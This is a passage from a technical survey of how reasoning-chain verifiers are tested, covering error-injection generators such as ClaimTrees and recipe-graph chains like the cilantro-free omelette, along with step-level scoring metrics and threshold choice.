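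This variant tests whether a verifier can spot an invented rule, separately from whether it can trace the rule's consequences. The prompted judge labelled nearly every step correctly here, although it had missed many propagated errors in the plain chains. But the variant contains no propagated errors, so a verifier can get a perfect score just by looking up each rule.

A chain with both kinds of error would detect both shortcuts. With VD → K4 inserted after step 4 and AZ → SG still missing, the D8 chain has ten steps. Steps 1–4, 6 and 7 are sound, and steps 5 and 8–10 are unsound. A verifier that rejects everything after the first error gets steps 6 and 7 wrong, and one that only looks up rules gets steps 9 and 10 wrong.

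## Corrupting a step and recomputing what follows

ClaimTrees makes a step unsound by removing a rule from the problem without changing the chain. The other way to inject an error is to change a step instead of the problem. This allows a wider range of errors, such as a miscalculation or a rule applied backwards, but the generator then needs a way to handle the steps after the changed one.

### Surface edits

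Early generators mostly left the later steps unchanged. In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) developed automatic scores for reasoning chains. To test the scores, they took reference solutions from six datasets and altered half of them using twelve rules. Eight of the rules work on any text: repeat a step, remove one, shuffle the steps, swap two of them, negate a step, add a step from another chain, introduce a grammatical mistake, or replace a name. The other four, for mathematics, shuffle the numbers or operations in a chain or replace one of them at random.

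Each chain received a single label, altered or unaltered, so the data can be used to test whether a score changes when a chain contains an error, but not whether it shows which step is wrong. Some edits also leave every step correct. A repeated step still follows from the problem, and shuffling the numbers in 3 + 5 = 8 can produce 5 + 3 = 8.

Scores detected an edit more easily when the edit left traces in the text. On one question-answering dataset, scores that compare steps with each other perfectly separated chains with a repeated step from unaltered ones. But Golovneva and colleagues found that scores that don't use a reference solution did not reliably detect removed steps, which leave no text to compare.

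Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Beam Search*, used similar edits to train a verifier that helps choose each step while a model is still writing. In one of their problems, Randy spends $10 on lunch and then a quarter of his remaining money on an ice cream that costs $5. The correct next step is that he had 5 × 4 = 20 dollars left after lunch. The verifier learns to rank this above three false steps:

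- a step with a wrong number, 10 × 4 = 40 dollars;
- a later step moved forward, which says that Randy had 20 + 10 = 30 dollars at first;
- a step about cookies from an unrelated problem.

The second is true, but no earlier step established the 20. All three are single candidates with no continuation, so a verifier cannot learn about propagated errors from them.

Zhu and colleagues considered these errors less diverse than those a verifier has to detect in practice. For a second round of training, they used a Llama 2 model to generate candidate steps and replaced the wrong-number step with the candidate that had the largest drop in score from the first verifier. The new errors were closer to natural ones, but their labels depended on the first verifier's scores, which could be wrong.

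### Why untouched lines give the error away

Suppose a shop buys 12 boxes of 6 pens, sells 20 pens and divides the rest equally among 4 shelves. The table shows the correct calculation and two ways of corrupting its first line.

| Line | Correct chain | Only line 1 changed | Line 1 changed, rest recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 6 = 72 | 12 × 6 = 76 | 12 × 6 = 76 |
| 2 | 72 − 20 = 52 | 72 − 20 = 52 | 76 − 20 = 56 |
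| 3 | 52 ÷ 4 = 13 | 52 ÷ 4 = 13 | 56 ÷ 4 = 14 |

In the third column, line 1 ends with 76 pens and line 2 starts with 72. A verifier can spot this contradiction without multiplying anything. One of the scores in *ROSCOE* is based on the highest estimated probability that any two steps contradict each other. A verifier that relied on such contradictions could do well on surface edits and still miss a mistake that later steps build on. It might also flag the wrong line, because the contradiction does not show whether 76 or 72 is correct.

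The edit also makes only one step unsound. Lines 2 and 3 are still sound because 72 follows from the problem, and the final answer is still correct. PRMBench may have few labelled propagated errors for the same reason.

In the last column, every line agrees with the one before it, so the verifier has to check the multiplication to find the first error. Lines 2 and 3 are propagated errors.

### A generator that recomputes the chain

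Chi and Wang automate this kind of recomputation for logic problems in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*. Their facts are symbols that can be true or false, and their rules combine the symbols with "and", "or", "if … then" and "exclusive or", which requires exactly one of two statements to be true. The generator works in six stages:

1. Build a correct chain. The generator starts from the conclusion and works backwards, choosing rules that could produce it and treating what they need as new goals. A symbolic prover, which is a program that derives conclusions by formal rules, checks that each step follows.
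2. Choose a position k for the first error.
3. Choose an error that fits the rule used at step k. An exclusive or, for example, can be misread as an ordinary "or", which lets both sides be true, or as an equivalence, which gives both sides the same value.
4. Ask the prover whether the corrupted conclusion still follows from what came before step k. If it does, reject the sample.
5. Add the corrupted conclusion to the known facts and recompute all later steps.
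6. Translate both chains into prose.

To state the conditions formally, let C⁺ = (s₁⁺, …, s_T⁺) be the correct chain and C⁻ the corrupted one. Let P_k be the initial facts together with the steps before step k. A step is "prefix-valid" if its conclusion can be derived from the facts and steps before it under the rules. Each example is a tuple (G, C⁺, C⁻, k, e), where G is the goal and e is the type of error, and it must satisfy three conditions:

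- s_t⁻ = s_t⁺ for every t < k;
- s_k⁻ is not prefix-valid with respect to P_k, and its fault is of type e;
- every step after k is recomputed from the state that s_k⁻ produces.

The first two conditions fix the position of the first error, and the third keeps the later steps from contradicting it.

The test in stage 4 guards against the same problem that a second route causes in ClaimTrees. Suppose A and B are known to be true, and the rule is that if A is true, then B or C is true. A step that confuses "or" with "and" would conclude that C is true. But if the problem also contains the fact D and the rule D → C, then C really is true. The generator discards this sample because the step's conclusion is supported even though its reasoning is bad.

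Recomputing later steps is less straightforward in logic than in arithmetic. The corrupted conclusion often contradicts the original facts and rules, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the generator cannot just derive what follows from everything now in the state. Chi and Wang keep the rule applications of the original chain and recompute their results. A rule may still fail to produce a conclusion. If the chain uses B → C and the error makes B false, neither C nor its negation follows from the rule, and a generator would have to try another error or another position.

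### A correct chain and its corrupted partner

In the example below, the given facts are A and E. Step 2 of the corrupted chain wrongly allows both sides of the exclusive or to be true.

| Step | Rule | Correct chain | Corrupted chain | Status in the corrupted chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If A, then B | B is true | B is true | sound |
| 2 | Exactly one of B and C | C is false | C is true | unsound, first error |
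| 3 | Exactly one of C and D | D is true | D is false | unsound, propagated error |
| 4 | If E, then F | F is true | F is true | sound |
| 5 | Exactly one of "D and F" and G | G is false | G is true | unsound, propagated error |

Step 4 comes after the error but does not depend on it, since E is a given fact. Chi and Wang would still label it negative. They define validity by what precedes a step, but in training they mark the corrupted step and every later one as negative, because the chain before those later steps is already invalid.

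Steps like this also occur in their own data. In one published chain, step 2 uses only an initial fact, not the result of step 1, so an error in step 1 would cause step 2 to be labeled negative even though it is sound. The labeled position of the first error would still be correct.

The errors are less varied than the number of types suggests. Of the 20,000 training examples, 54% either confuse an exclusive or with something else or mix up "and" and "or". Eight other types make up the remaining 46%. This is the distribution after Chi and Wang adjusted the mix to make the most common types less dominant.

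### Errors that leave the conclusion true

Four of the eleven error types are structural: applying a rule backwards, repeating an established step, skipping a prerequisite, and using two steps to justify each other. Together they make up 21.5% of the training set. The test in stage 4 does not work for these errors because the conclusion of a badly constructed step may still follow from the problem.

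In one published example, about a baker called Monkey Buns, the correct chain derives a fact labelled F5 in step 4 and uses it to derive F3 in step 5. The corrupted chain skips the derivation of F5 and goes straight to F3. But the initial facts, the earlier steps and the rules still imply F5, and therefore F3. The prover would find F3 derivable and reject the sample, even though the omission is the intended error. For structural errors, Chi and Wang therefore check whether the step violates the direction of a rule, the order of the dependencies or the ban on circular support.

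This solves the practical problem, but such examples do not fit the formal definition. F3 can be derived from what came before, so the step that states it is prefix-valid under a literal reading of the definition. Both chains also correctly conclude that Monkey Buns never took over the family bakery. The last three steps of the corrupted chain are labelled negative, although the problem supports all three conclusions.

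A repeated step is an even clearer case, because it is valid and the chain has already established its conclusion, yet it and every later step count as negative. A verifier that checks only soundness would lose points, as it would with the redundant steps in PRMBench. Researchers who want to test soundness should therefore score structural errors separately or leave them out.

### From symbols to prose

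To write the prose version, a language model first invents a short background story for a named character, then writes two sentences for each symbol, one for when it is true and one for when it is false. Both chains draw on the same set of sentences, so they should differ only where their reasoning differs.

The model has information about which steps are wrong when it translates them, so its wording could reveal the errors to a verifier. Chi and Wang therefore tell it to avoid words such as "mistake", "invalid", "unsupported" and "assumes" in the text that the PRM will read. This removes obvious clues, but subtler differences in phrasing could remain. One way to check would be to train a classifier to tell correct steps from corrupted ones, giving it single steps without their context. If it succeeded, the wording would be revealing the labels.

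The goal can also reveal an error. In a second published example, the goal is that a character called London learned to navigate by sound, and the corrupted chain concludes that London did not. The error is in the last step, so there is nothing to recompute. The prompt for training the PRM includes the goal, so a model could reject this step just by comparing it with the goal.

Translation can also make a correct chain look wrong. The correct London chain concludes in step 2 that part of London's work is mapping whale songs, and in step 4 that London's career keeps them on dry land. The symbolic rules support both conclusions, but many readers would see a contradiction because they associate mapping whale songs with working at sea. The prover checks only the symbols, so its guarantee covers the prose only if the translation is accurate and the reader ignores such associations. ClaimTrees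 avoids this problem because it never turns its symbols into statements about the world.

### Labels from a planner

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (Pisano and Navigli, 2026) replaces the prover with a planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. It describes each problem in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which specifies when an action is possible and what it changes. Each step of the reasoning chain is a single action.

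In BlocksWorld, one of the domains, a robot arm moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to put A on B. The shortest plan has four actions: lift C off A, put C on the table, pick up A, and put A on B. At the start, the generator might consider three actions.

| Action | What the programs find | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up A | Impossible, because C is on top of A | 0 |
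| Pick up B | Possible, but the best plan from there starts by putting B back | 0.5 |
| Lift C off A | The first action of a shortest plan | 1 |

To label an action, the generator checks whether it is possible in the current state. If it is, the generator works out the next state and runs the planner to find the best plan from there. An action gets 0.25 if the goal has become unreachable, and 0.5 if the best plan has to return to an earlier state. Of the remaining actions, those on a shortest plan get 1 and the others get 0.75. If every action counts equally toward a plan's length, an action is on a shortest plan exactly when it reduces the number of actions still needed by one.

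BlocksWorld has no dead ends because the arm can undo every move. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, has them because a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out. An example of a 0.75 action would be a robot setting off on a longer route that still reaches its destination without retracing its path.

The planner uses a search method that guarantees a shortest plan, so the labels do not depend on human judgement or on sampled continuations. Pisano and Navigli generated 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in eleven domains. They avoided very long plans, and the shortest plan for a problem averages about eight actions.

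However, the labels measure progress towards the goal, and most have little to do with soundness. Only the label 0 marks an impossible action. Picking up B is allowed, so a verifier that checks only whether each action is possible would accept it.

The published algorithm also does not carry errors forward. In each state, it samples several random actions, labels them and turns them into sentences. It then takes the best action to reach the next state, regardless of which actions it sampled. The labels therefore show how good an action is from a state on a shortest plan, but not which later steps a mistake would affect.

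Pisano and Navigli name two further weaknesses. The sentences come from templates and read less naturally than a model's own reasoning. Most labels are 0, 0.5 or 1, with few values in between.

### Errors written by a language model

Provers and planners need explicit rules, which much of medicine lacks. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses language models to write the errors. It starts from correct chains for medical questions, some written by experts and some by models, and defines 14 types of error, including inventing a test result, leaving out a safety check and ignoring information about the patient.

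For each chain, the generator selects one to three error types that suit the question, and one of three language models, used in rotation, writes a separate corrupted version for each type. The generator also makes versions that combine two or three error types. The finished benchmark keeps one corrupted chain per question.

One of its chains invents a result for AFP, a blood marker for some tumours, in step 5. Steps 8 and 9 rely on that result, but the chain reaches the correct diagnosis. Chains like this contain propagated errors in realistic medical language, which neither ClaimTrees nor a planner can produce. Corrupted chains average 9.6 steps, with 3.3 labelled wrong and the first error at about step 3. About two of the roughly six later steps are therefore labelled wrong, a larger share than in PRMBench.

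The labels are less certain than those of Chi and Wang. A program corrects the model's list of changed steps by comparing the corrupted text with the original, but no prover confirms that a changed step is unsound, so it can still be correct. An unchanged step can also lose its support if the model has altered or deleted something it depends on. When the error is a deleted step, the label has to go on a neighbouring one.

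Composite errors make later steps even harder to interpret. If two errors precede a step, the step may depend on either, both or neither, and one error may cancel the effect of the other. Chi and Wang can compare each corrupted chain with a partner that differs by a single injected error. A composite chain has no such partner, so if a verifier rejects a late step, the rejection does not show which error it detected.

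Because the generator cannot check its own candidates, 86 physicians reviewed them, and in nearly all cases a second physician checked the first one's work. On a sample of 1,000 candidates with independent labels, the physicians agreed on 84.7% of the steps, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69. A physician's correction entered the benchmark only if at least two of three language models supported it, a rule that removed 1,600 candidates. Some of these may have been cases in which the physicians were right and the models were wrong, which a test of language models should include.

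When Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained a PRM on the data without the physicians' review, it detected 70.1% of the wrong steps in the test set and raised a false alarm in 5.6% of the error-free chains. After training on the reviewed data, the figures were 76.7% and 2.1%. This suggests that the language models' own labels contained enough mistakes to affect training, although some of the gap may reflect the physicians' labelling habits, since the test labels went through the same review.

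## Building a test from recipe graphs

Medicine has few explicit rules about which step depends on which, but recipes have many, such as cracking an egg before beating it. CaptainCookRecipes takes rules like this from an existing cooking dataset and turns them into reasoning chains with injected errors. The labels therefore follow from stated rules, as in ClaimTrees, but the steps describe an everyday activity.

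### What CaptainCook4D recorded

For *CaptainCook4D*, Peddi, Arya and colleagues (2023) filmed eight people cooking in ten kitchens. The 384 recordings total 94.5 hours and cover 24 WikiHow recipes that each take 30 minutes or less to prepare. The cooks wore a camera and an augmented-reality headset, so the film shows the work from their point of view.

In 173 recordings the cook follows the recipe, and in the other 211 the cook departs from it, on purpose or by accident. In one recording of cucumber raita, three of the four errors were deliberate, and the fourth was an accident in which the cook forgot to peel the cucumber. Peddi and colleagues sorted the errors into seven types: preparation (such as using the wrong ingredient), measurement, technique, timing, temperature, missing steps and steps in the wrong order.

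The dataset was made to study errors in filmed cooking, with the aim of developing systems that could guide people through a procedure. It was not designed to test verifiers of written reasoning. In one of the original experiments, two video-language models of the time answered a yes-or-no question about each step, and both detected fewer than 4% of the errors.

Peddi and colleagues had drawn up recipe graphs to plan the recordings, and You and colleagues used only these graphs, not the films or the errors in them. A recipe graph is a directed graph whose nodes are cooking steps and whose arrows show which steps must come before others.

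### From recipe text to graph

Peddi and colleagues marked every action in the text of a recipe, then rewrote the text as a list of steps with one action each. They used an annotation tool to draw an arrow from one step to another wherever the first had to come before the second. They also added two dummy nodes, START and END, so that every graph has a single beginning and end. The format builds on the recipe flow graphs that Yamakata, Mori and Carroll published in 2020.

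The arrows never form a loop, so at least one order satisfies all of them, and any such order is a valid way to cook the dish. The cooks in the recordings received one of these orders on a tablet. The recipes average about 15 steps, ranging from 7 for spiced hot chocolate to 25 for a broccoli stir-fry.

People decided which recipe steps depend on which, and someone else might disagree about some of these dependencies. The rules in ClaimTrees cannot be mistaken, because a program invents them.

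### From graph to reasoning chain

The published description and example imply a construction in six stages:

1. Put the steps of a recipe in a valid order.
2. Write a rule for each step, stating that it can happen only after its prerequisites and only if all the ingredients are available. Each rule is a base claim.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini list the ingredients that each step uses, and add a base claim for each ingredient, such as "We have egg."
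4. Delete one ingredient at random from the base claims.
5. Write the reasoning chain from a template. Each step states that the prerequisites are complete, names the ingredients it needs, and concludes that the cook can now do the step and has done it.
6. Label as unsound every step that needs the deleted ingredient, and every step that depends on an unsound step.

As in ClaimTrees, the chain itself stays the same, so it still refers to the missing ingredient as if it were available.

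The label rule can be stated exactly. Let A be the set of ingredients that remain in the problem. For a step s, let I(s) be the ingredients it needs and P(s) its prerequisites. Taking START as sound, s is sound if it meets two conditions:

- every ingredient in I(s) is in A;
- every step in P(s) is sound.

A program can work through the chain once from the beginning, because each step comes after all its prerequisites.

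### The omelette without cilantro

You and colleagues print one complete example, a herb omelette with fried tomatoes. The problem has 21 base claims: sixteen rules (one for each of the recipe's fifteen steps and one for END), four ingredients (egg, tomato, oil and ground black pepper), and a statement that the cook has started. The deleted ingredient is cilantro.

| Step | Action | Prerequisites | Ingredient named | Label |
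|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chop the cilantro | START | cilantro | unsound, first error |
| 2 | Crack an egg into a bowl | START | egg | sound |
| 3 | Take a tomato | START | tomato | sound |
| 4 | Add pepper to the bowl | START | pepper | sound |
| 5 | Add the chopped cilantro to the bowl | 1 | cilantro | unsound |
| 6 | Cut the tomato in two | 3 | tomato | sound |
| 7 | Beat the contents of the bowl | 2, 4 and 5 | none | unsound |
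| 8 | Heat oil in a frying pan | 6 and 7 | oil | unsound |
| 9 | Cook the tomatoes cut-side down | 8 | tomatoes | unsound |
| 10 | Scoop the tomatoes from the pan | 9 | none | unsound |
| 11 | Put the tomatoes on a serving plate | 10 | none | unsound |
| 12 | Pour the egg mixture into the pan | 11 | none | unsound |
| 13 | Stir gently | 12 | none | unsound |
| 14 | Stop stirring when the egg is nearly cooked | 13 | none | unsound |
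| 15 | Transfer the omelette to the plate | 14 | none | unsound |
| 16 | END | 15 | none | unsound |

Four steps are sound and twelve are unsound. Step 1 is unsound because the problem lists no cilantro. Step 5 is unsound both because it uses cilantro and because it depends on step 1. Step 7 needs no ingredient of its own, and two of its three prerequisites are sound, but the third is adding the cilantro, so step 7 is unsound too. Every later step depends on step 7, directly or through other steps, so steps 7 to 16 are ten propagated errors.

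Steps 2, 3, 4 and 6 come after the first error but do not depend on it. The cook can crack the egg, add the pepper, and take and cut the tomato whether or not there is any cilantro.

### What the graph adds to a straight chain

Rejecting every step from the first error onwards works on a plain ClaimTrees chain, but in the omelette example it rejects all sixteen steps, including the four sound ones. A verifier that only compares each step with the ingredient list rejects steps 1 and 5 but accepts the rest, missing all ten propagated errors. To label the whole chain correctly, a verifier has to follow the dependencies.

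The omelette also has steps with several prerequisites. A cooking step needs all its prerequisites and has only one rule, whereas in ClaimTrees one route to a symbol is enough. Adding arrows to a recipe graph can make more steps unsound but can never make an unsound step sound, so the generator doesn't need to search for alternative routes after the deletion.

This also means that a verifier cannot accept a step just because most of its support holds. For step 7, it has to check the egg, the pepper and the cilantro, and if any one of them fails, the step is labeled incorrect.

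### Changing the order of the steps

The omelette's steps can go in 252 valid orders. These differ only in the first seven steps, because from step 8 onwards each step depends on the one before. A step's label does not depend on its position in the chain, so every order has the same four sound steps and the same twelve unsound ones.

The position of the first error does change. Chopping the cilantro can come first, as in the published chain, or as late as fifth, after the cook has dealt with the egg, the pepper and the tomato. If it comes fifth, the four sound steps come first and twelve unsound steps follow, as in a straight chain. A verifier that used the shortcut of rejecting everything after the first error would then get a perfect score.

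An experimenter could use this to compare a verifier's verdicts on the same step at different positions in the recipe. If the verifier accepts cutting the tomato when it comes before the cilantro step but rejects it when it comes after, the nearby error is affecting a verdict it should not. ClaimTrees chains do not allow this comparison, because each step needs the result of the previous one.

### Dropping a different ingredient

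Only the version without cilantro appears in the paper, but the same rules determine the labels for the other four ingredients.

| Missing ingredient | Steps that name it | Other steps that fail | Unsound | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cilantro | 1, 5 | 7–16 | 12 | 4 |
| Egg | 2 | 7–16 | 11 | 5 |
| Pepper | 4 | 7–16 | 11 | 5 |
| Tomato | 3, 6, 9 | 8, 10–16 | 11 | 5 |
| Oil | 8 | 9–16 | 9 | 7 |

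END, the last line of the chain, is unsound in every row. This holds for all the recipes, whichever ingredient is missing, because every step eventually leads to END and a graph can't finish anywhere else. The last line is also always wrong in the plain ClaimTrees chains. The published construction includes no error-free version, so it can't expose a verifier that has learned to reject the last line regardless of its content.

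Unsound steps are also the majority across the whole recipe dataset, at about 57%, judging by the scores of a verifier that gave every step the same label. The share is slightly smaller in the plain ClaimTrees chains. On DebugML, You and colleagues write that the recipe data contain fewer propagated errors than ClaimTrees. That may be true of the number per chain, because some ClaimTrees chains are much longer, but not of the proportion of unsound steps.

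The 24 recipe graphs yield a limited number of problems. You et al. do not state how many recipe chains they used. If every recipe had five ingredients, as the omelette does, the graphs would yield 120 problems. Reordering the steps produces many more chains, but they share the same 24 sets of rules, so results on them would depend heavily on the peculiarities of a few recipes.

### Ingredient lists written by a model

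The labels depend on GPT-4o-mini's lists of the ingredients each step needs. Its lists for the omelette are inconsistent. Step 9 requires "tomatoes", while the base claim provides "tomato". The lists include tomato for cutting and cooking, but not for scooping the tomatoes from the pan or putting them on the plate. They also omit egg from the step of pouring the egg mixture.

These gaps do no harm in the omelette example. The steps with incomplete lists all depend on earlier steps with complete lists, so the graph still links them to a missing tomato or egg.

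The danger is greater when a recipe uses the same ingredient on two separate branches. Suppose a cook adds salt to both a sauce and the pasta water, but the model lists salt only for the sauce. If the generator then deletes salt, it will still label the step of salting the water as sound, and a verifier that correctly rejects that step will lose a point. If the model instead lists an ingredient that a step does not need, the generator can wrongly label that step and everything that depends on it as unsound.

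You and colleagues do not report checking the lists. It would not take long, because the 24 recipes have only 358 steps between them.

### What the wording leaves open

The problems are awkwardly worded because each CaptainCook4D node gives the action and then the full step, and the generator copies both. This produces phrases such as "Chop-Chop 2 tbsp cilantro" and "put-put tomatoes on a serving plate". DebugML presents the same example in smoother English. Both versions have the same labels, so an experimenter could run a verifier on each to see how much of its error rate comes from the phrasing.

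Other difficulties would remain even if the prose were better. The rules require "all the ingredients" without listing them. This is meant to cover only the ingredients for that step, which the verifier has to work out from the step itself. But the phrase can also mean all the ingredients of the recipe, in which case the missing cilantro blocks every step and cracking the egg is unsound too.

The problem also doesn't state that the cook has no cilantro. It lists four available ingredients, and the verifier has to assume the list is complete. Readers of real recipes rarely assume this, because recipes often leave out water and sometimes salt.

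The third ambiguity is that a rule allows the cook to crack the egg once the conditions hold, but the chain concludes that the cook has cracked it. A very literal verifier could therefore reject even the four sound steps. A few extra sentences in the problem would remove all three ambiguities by defining the ingredients for each step, stating that the list is complete, and stating that the cook carries out every step the rules allow.

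### When the rules and the kitchen disagree

Under the stated rules, nobody can beat the contents of the bowl until the cilantro is in it, so every step from step 7 onwards is unsound. This holds even though most cooks who had no cilantro would leave it out, beat the egg with the pepper and still make a good omelette.

The labels for steps 8 to 11 are even stranger. These steps cover heating the oil, frying the tomatoes and putting them on a plate, none of which involves the egg mixture. They fail because the graph places beating the eggs before heating the oil. That order is sensible for one person at one stove, but it isn't physically necessary.

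Whether such labels are a defect depends on the purpose of the test. If the test is meant to show whether a verifier can apply given rules even when they conflict with what it knows, the omelette is a harder test than ClaimTrees, whose symbols have no meaning. But the labels penalise good judgement if the purpose is to test whether a verifier recognises bad reasoning about the world. On DebugML, the dataset's makers cite "fuzzier cooking logic" as a reason perfect reasoning is harder for their method, which scored lower on the recipes than on ClaimTrees.

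The omelette graph can be used to measure the effect. Cracking the egg and adding the pepper have the same position in the graph, because each can happen at the start and each must happen before the contents of the bowl are beaten. Deleting the egg or the pepper leads to eleven unsound steps, and ten of these (steps 7 to 16) are the same in both versions. In practice, an omelette needs eggs, but leaving out the pepper hardly matters. A verifier that follows the rules should give the same verdicts on those ten steps in both versions. If it rejects them when the egg is missing but accepts them when the pepper is missing, it is relying on knowledge of cooking.

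Such knowledge may also come from training data, since the recipes are on a public website. A model trained on the original omelette recipe, which lists cilantro as an ingredient, may treat the cilantro as available even though the problem leaves it out.

### Other errors the graphs could support

A recipe graph can represent errors other than a missing ingredient. A generator could delete a step, so that the cook beats the contents of the bowl without having cracked the egg. It could also move a step earlier, so that the cook pours the egg mixture into the pan while the tomatoes are still in it. Peddi and colleagues gave some of their cooks scripts with these two kinds of error, missing steps and steps in the wrong order. They also point out that one can use a graph to check whether the cook in a recording followed a correct sequence.

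The graphs mostly cannot represent the other five error types in CaptainCook4D, because they record the order of the steps but not how well the cook carries them out. Using a tablespoon of pepper instead of half a teaspoon, or frying the tomatoes for too long, does not violate that order. To label the consequences of such mistakes, a generator would need information about how each step changes the food. Peddi and colleagues suggest more detailed graphs of this kind as future work.

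The annotations of the recordings also include errors that the cooks made by accident, such as the unpeeled cucumber. Writing the recordings up as chains of steps could let researchers compare a verifier's performance on natural human errors and injected ones in the same recipes. The missing ingredients in CaptainCookRecipes do not allow that comparison.

### Tracking ingredients instead of steps

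For *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation*, Toyooka, Aizawa and Yamakata (2025) collected about 25,000 recipes from the website of a Japanese television cookery programme. For 100 of them, two annotators recorded which foods exist after each step, what state they are in, and which food turned into which, such as a raw egg becoming a beaten egg.

Each step removes the foods it uses up from the set of existing foods and adds the foods it produces. Spreadsheet checks helped prevent ingredients from disappearing or appearing by mistake. The format also allows for an ingredient that the cook divides and later recombines, such as cheese that goes partly into a sauce and partly on top. Toyooka and colleagues report that earlier methods for extracting recipe graphs from text could not handle this well.

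The dataset tests whether language models understand how ingredients change. In one task, the model has to name every food that contains a particular ingredient at a given step. Someone building a test for verifiers could use the same annotations to trace a missing ingredient through the recipe.

The labels would differ from those in CaptainCookRecipes. In the omelette, the missing cilantro would affect the chopped cilantro, the egg mixture and the omelette, but not the oil or the tomatoes. Steps 8 to 11 would become sound, leaving eight unsound steps instead of twelve. These labels are closer to what a cook would accept, though they still treat cilantro as essential. They would also miss some errors that the arrows reveal. Pouring the eggs over the tomatoes uses only available ingredients, so the generator would need the order of the steps to detect that mistake.

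Some instructions refer to an earlier step by number, and in the full collection that step is usually the one immediately before. Toyooka and colleagues chose 100 recipes in which references to near and distant steps are about equally common, which also makes the recipes useful for testing verifiers. A test built from them would contain more errors caused by a much earlier step, which a verifier cannot find by checking each step only against the previous one.

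*FABLE* (Pallagani, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) is another possible source. It contains 2,400 questions about how information passes from step to step in cooking recipes, travel routes and automated plans. It provides questions and answers, not reasoning chains, so a generator would still have to turn the underlying procedures into chains and inject the errors. But testing a verifier on the travel routes and plans too would show whether its difficulties with recipes come from following dependencies in general or from the loose logic of cooking.

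## Scoring a verifier when every label is known

Even with a label for every step, an experimenter can score the same verdicts in several ways, and the results can differ widely. Some measures count every step, while others count only whether the verifier found the first error. If the verifier gives numerical scores instead of verdicts, the experimenter also has to choose a cut-off.

### Precision, recall and F1

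In the nine-step D8 chain from ClaimTrees, step 7 uses a rule missing from the problem, and steps 8 and 9 rely on step 7. A program that only looks up each step's rule in the problem would flag step 7 and accept the other eight steps.

Precision is the share of verdicts of one kind that are correct. Recall is the share of steps with a given label that the verifier identifies. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

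| Label | Steps with this label | Steps given this verdict | Correct verdicts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Sound | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The program never raises a false alarm, so its precision on unsound steps is perfect, but it misses two of the three. Macro-precision, macro-recall and macro-F1 average the two rows, giving 0.88, 0.67 and 0.68. You et al. report all three.

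Macro-recall averages the recall on sound steps and the recall on unsound steps, so both labels have equal weight however many steps each has. If 90% of the steps in a dataset are sound, a verifier that accepts every step is right 90% of the time, but its macro-recall is only 0.50 because it finds none of the unsound steps.

*MPBench* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about images and text, uses the same measure under the name RM-Score. The score is the average of the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for incorrect steps, but users who care more about one kind of mistake can weight the two differently.

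### Accuracy over all steps and on the first error

Accuracy over all steps is the share of verdicts that are correct, which is 7/9, or 0.78, for the lookup program. First-error accuracy is the share of chains in which the verifier correctly identifies the earliest error. The lookup program identifies it as step 7, so this chain counts as correct even though the program misses both propagated errors.

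Zheng and colleagues use a related score for ProcessBench, which they call F1. It is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier identifies the first error and the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A verifier that accepts every solution scores 0, because it finds no errors. *MPBench* attributes its F1 for incorrect steps to ProcessBench, but MPBench counts steps and ProcessBench counts whole solutions, so an F1 of 0.60 on one is not directly comparable to an F1 of 0.60 on the other.

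The ProcessBench score also needs some solutions without errors. Nobody could calculate it on the plain ClaimTrees chains, which always lack a rule.

First-error accuracy is usually lower than accuracy over all steps, partly because a verifier that judges each step separately must be right about every step up to and including the error. To name step 7 as the first error, it must accept steps 1 to 6 and reject step 7. In Chi and Wang's *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, the best of five models judged 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of chains. This gap alone is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that locating the first error is more than ordinary step classification. A verifier that judged each step correctly with a probability of 94.1%, independently of the others, would locate an error at step 3 about 83% of the time and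 one at step 6 about 69% of the time.

### Turning a score into a verdict

Many verifiers return a number between 0 and 1 for each step. The experimenter picks a threshold and treats steps below it as unsound.

In experiments by You and colleagues, a language model judged whether the premises supported a step by choosing one of seven answers, from "Very Likely" (scored 1.0) through "Neutral" (0.5) to "Very Unlikely" (0). A verifier that queries the model once per step can therefore produce only seven scores. Their proposed method averages over many random selections of premises, so it also produces intermediate scores.

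The omelette recipe shows how much the threshold can matter. Their method gave at least 0.80 to each of the four sound steps, 0.35 to chopping the missing cilantro, and at most 0.21 to the other unsound steps. Any threshold between 0.35 and 0.80 gives correct verdicts on all sixteen steps. With a threshold of 0.30, the verifier wrongly accepts only the chopping step, but because that step is the first error, it would name step 5, adding the cilantro to the bowl, instead. Accuracy over all steps would be 94%, while first-error accuracy on this chain would be zero.

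For each verifier, You and colleagues chose a threshold by cross-validation. They divided each dataset into five parts and tried every score that occurred in one part as a threshold. They kept the one with the highest macro-F1 and tested it on the other four parts. They did this once for each part, and the published scores are averages over the five rounds.

Cross-validation never tests a threshold on the chains used to choose it, but the test chains come from the same dataset, with the same templates and roughly the same share of unsound steps. You et al. also adjusted the prompts by hand after looking at results on each dataset, and cross-validating the threshold does not correct for that. The scores therefore estimate how well a verifier works after someone has adapted it using labeled data of the same kind.

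The standard deviations between rounds can understate how much the score would change on a new set of chains. Any two of the five test sets share three quarters of their chains, so their scores tend to be close.

The search can also miss a threshold that would score higher. In the ClaimTrees variant with one invented step among four sound ones, one verifier had a macro-precision of 0.100 and a macro-F1 of 0.167, which are the scores for marking every step unsound. Marking every step sound would have given a macro-F1 of 0.44. The verifier probably gave every step the same score, which left the search with only one threshold to try. Adding one threshold below the lowest score and one above the highest would let the search consider both marking every step sound and marking every step unsound.

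### Why a threshold may not carry over

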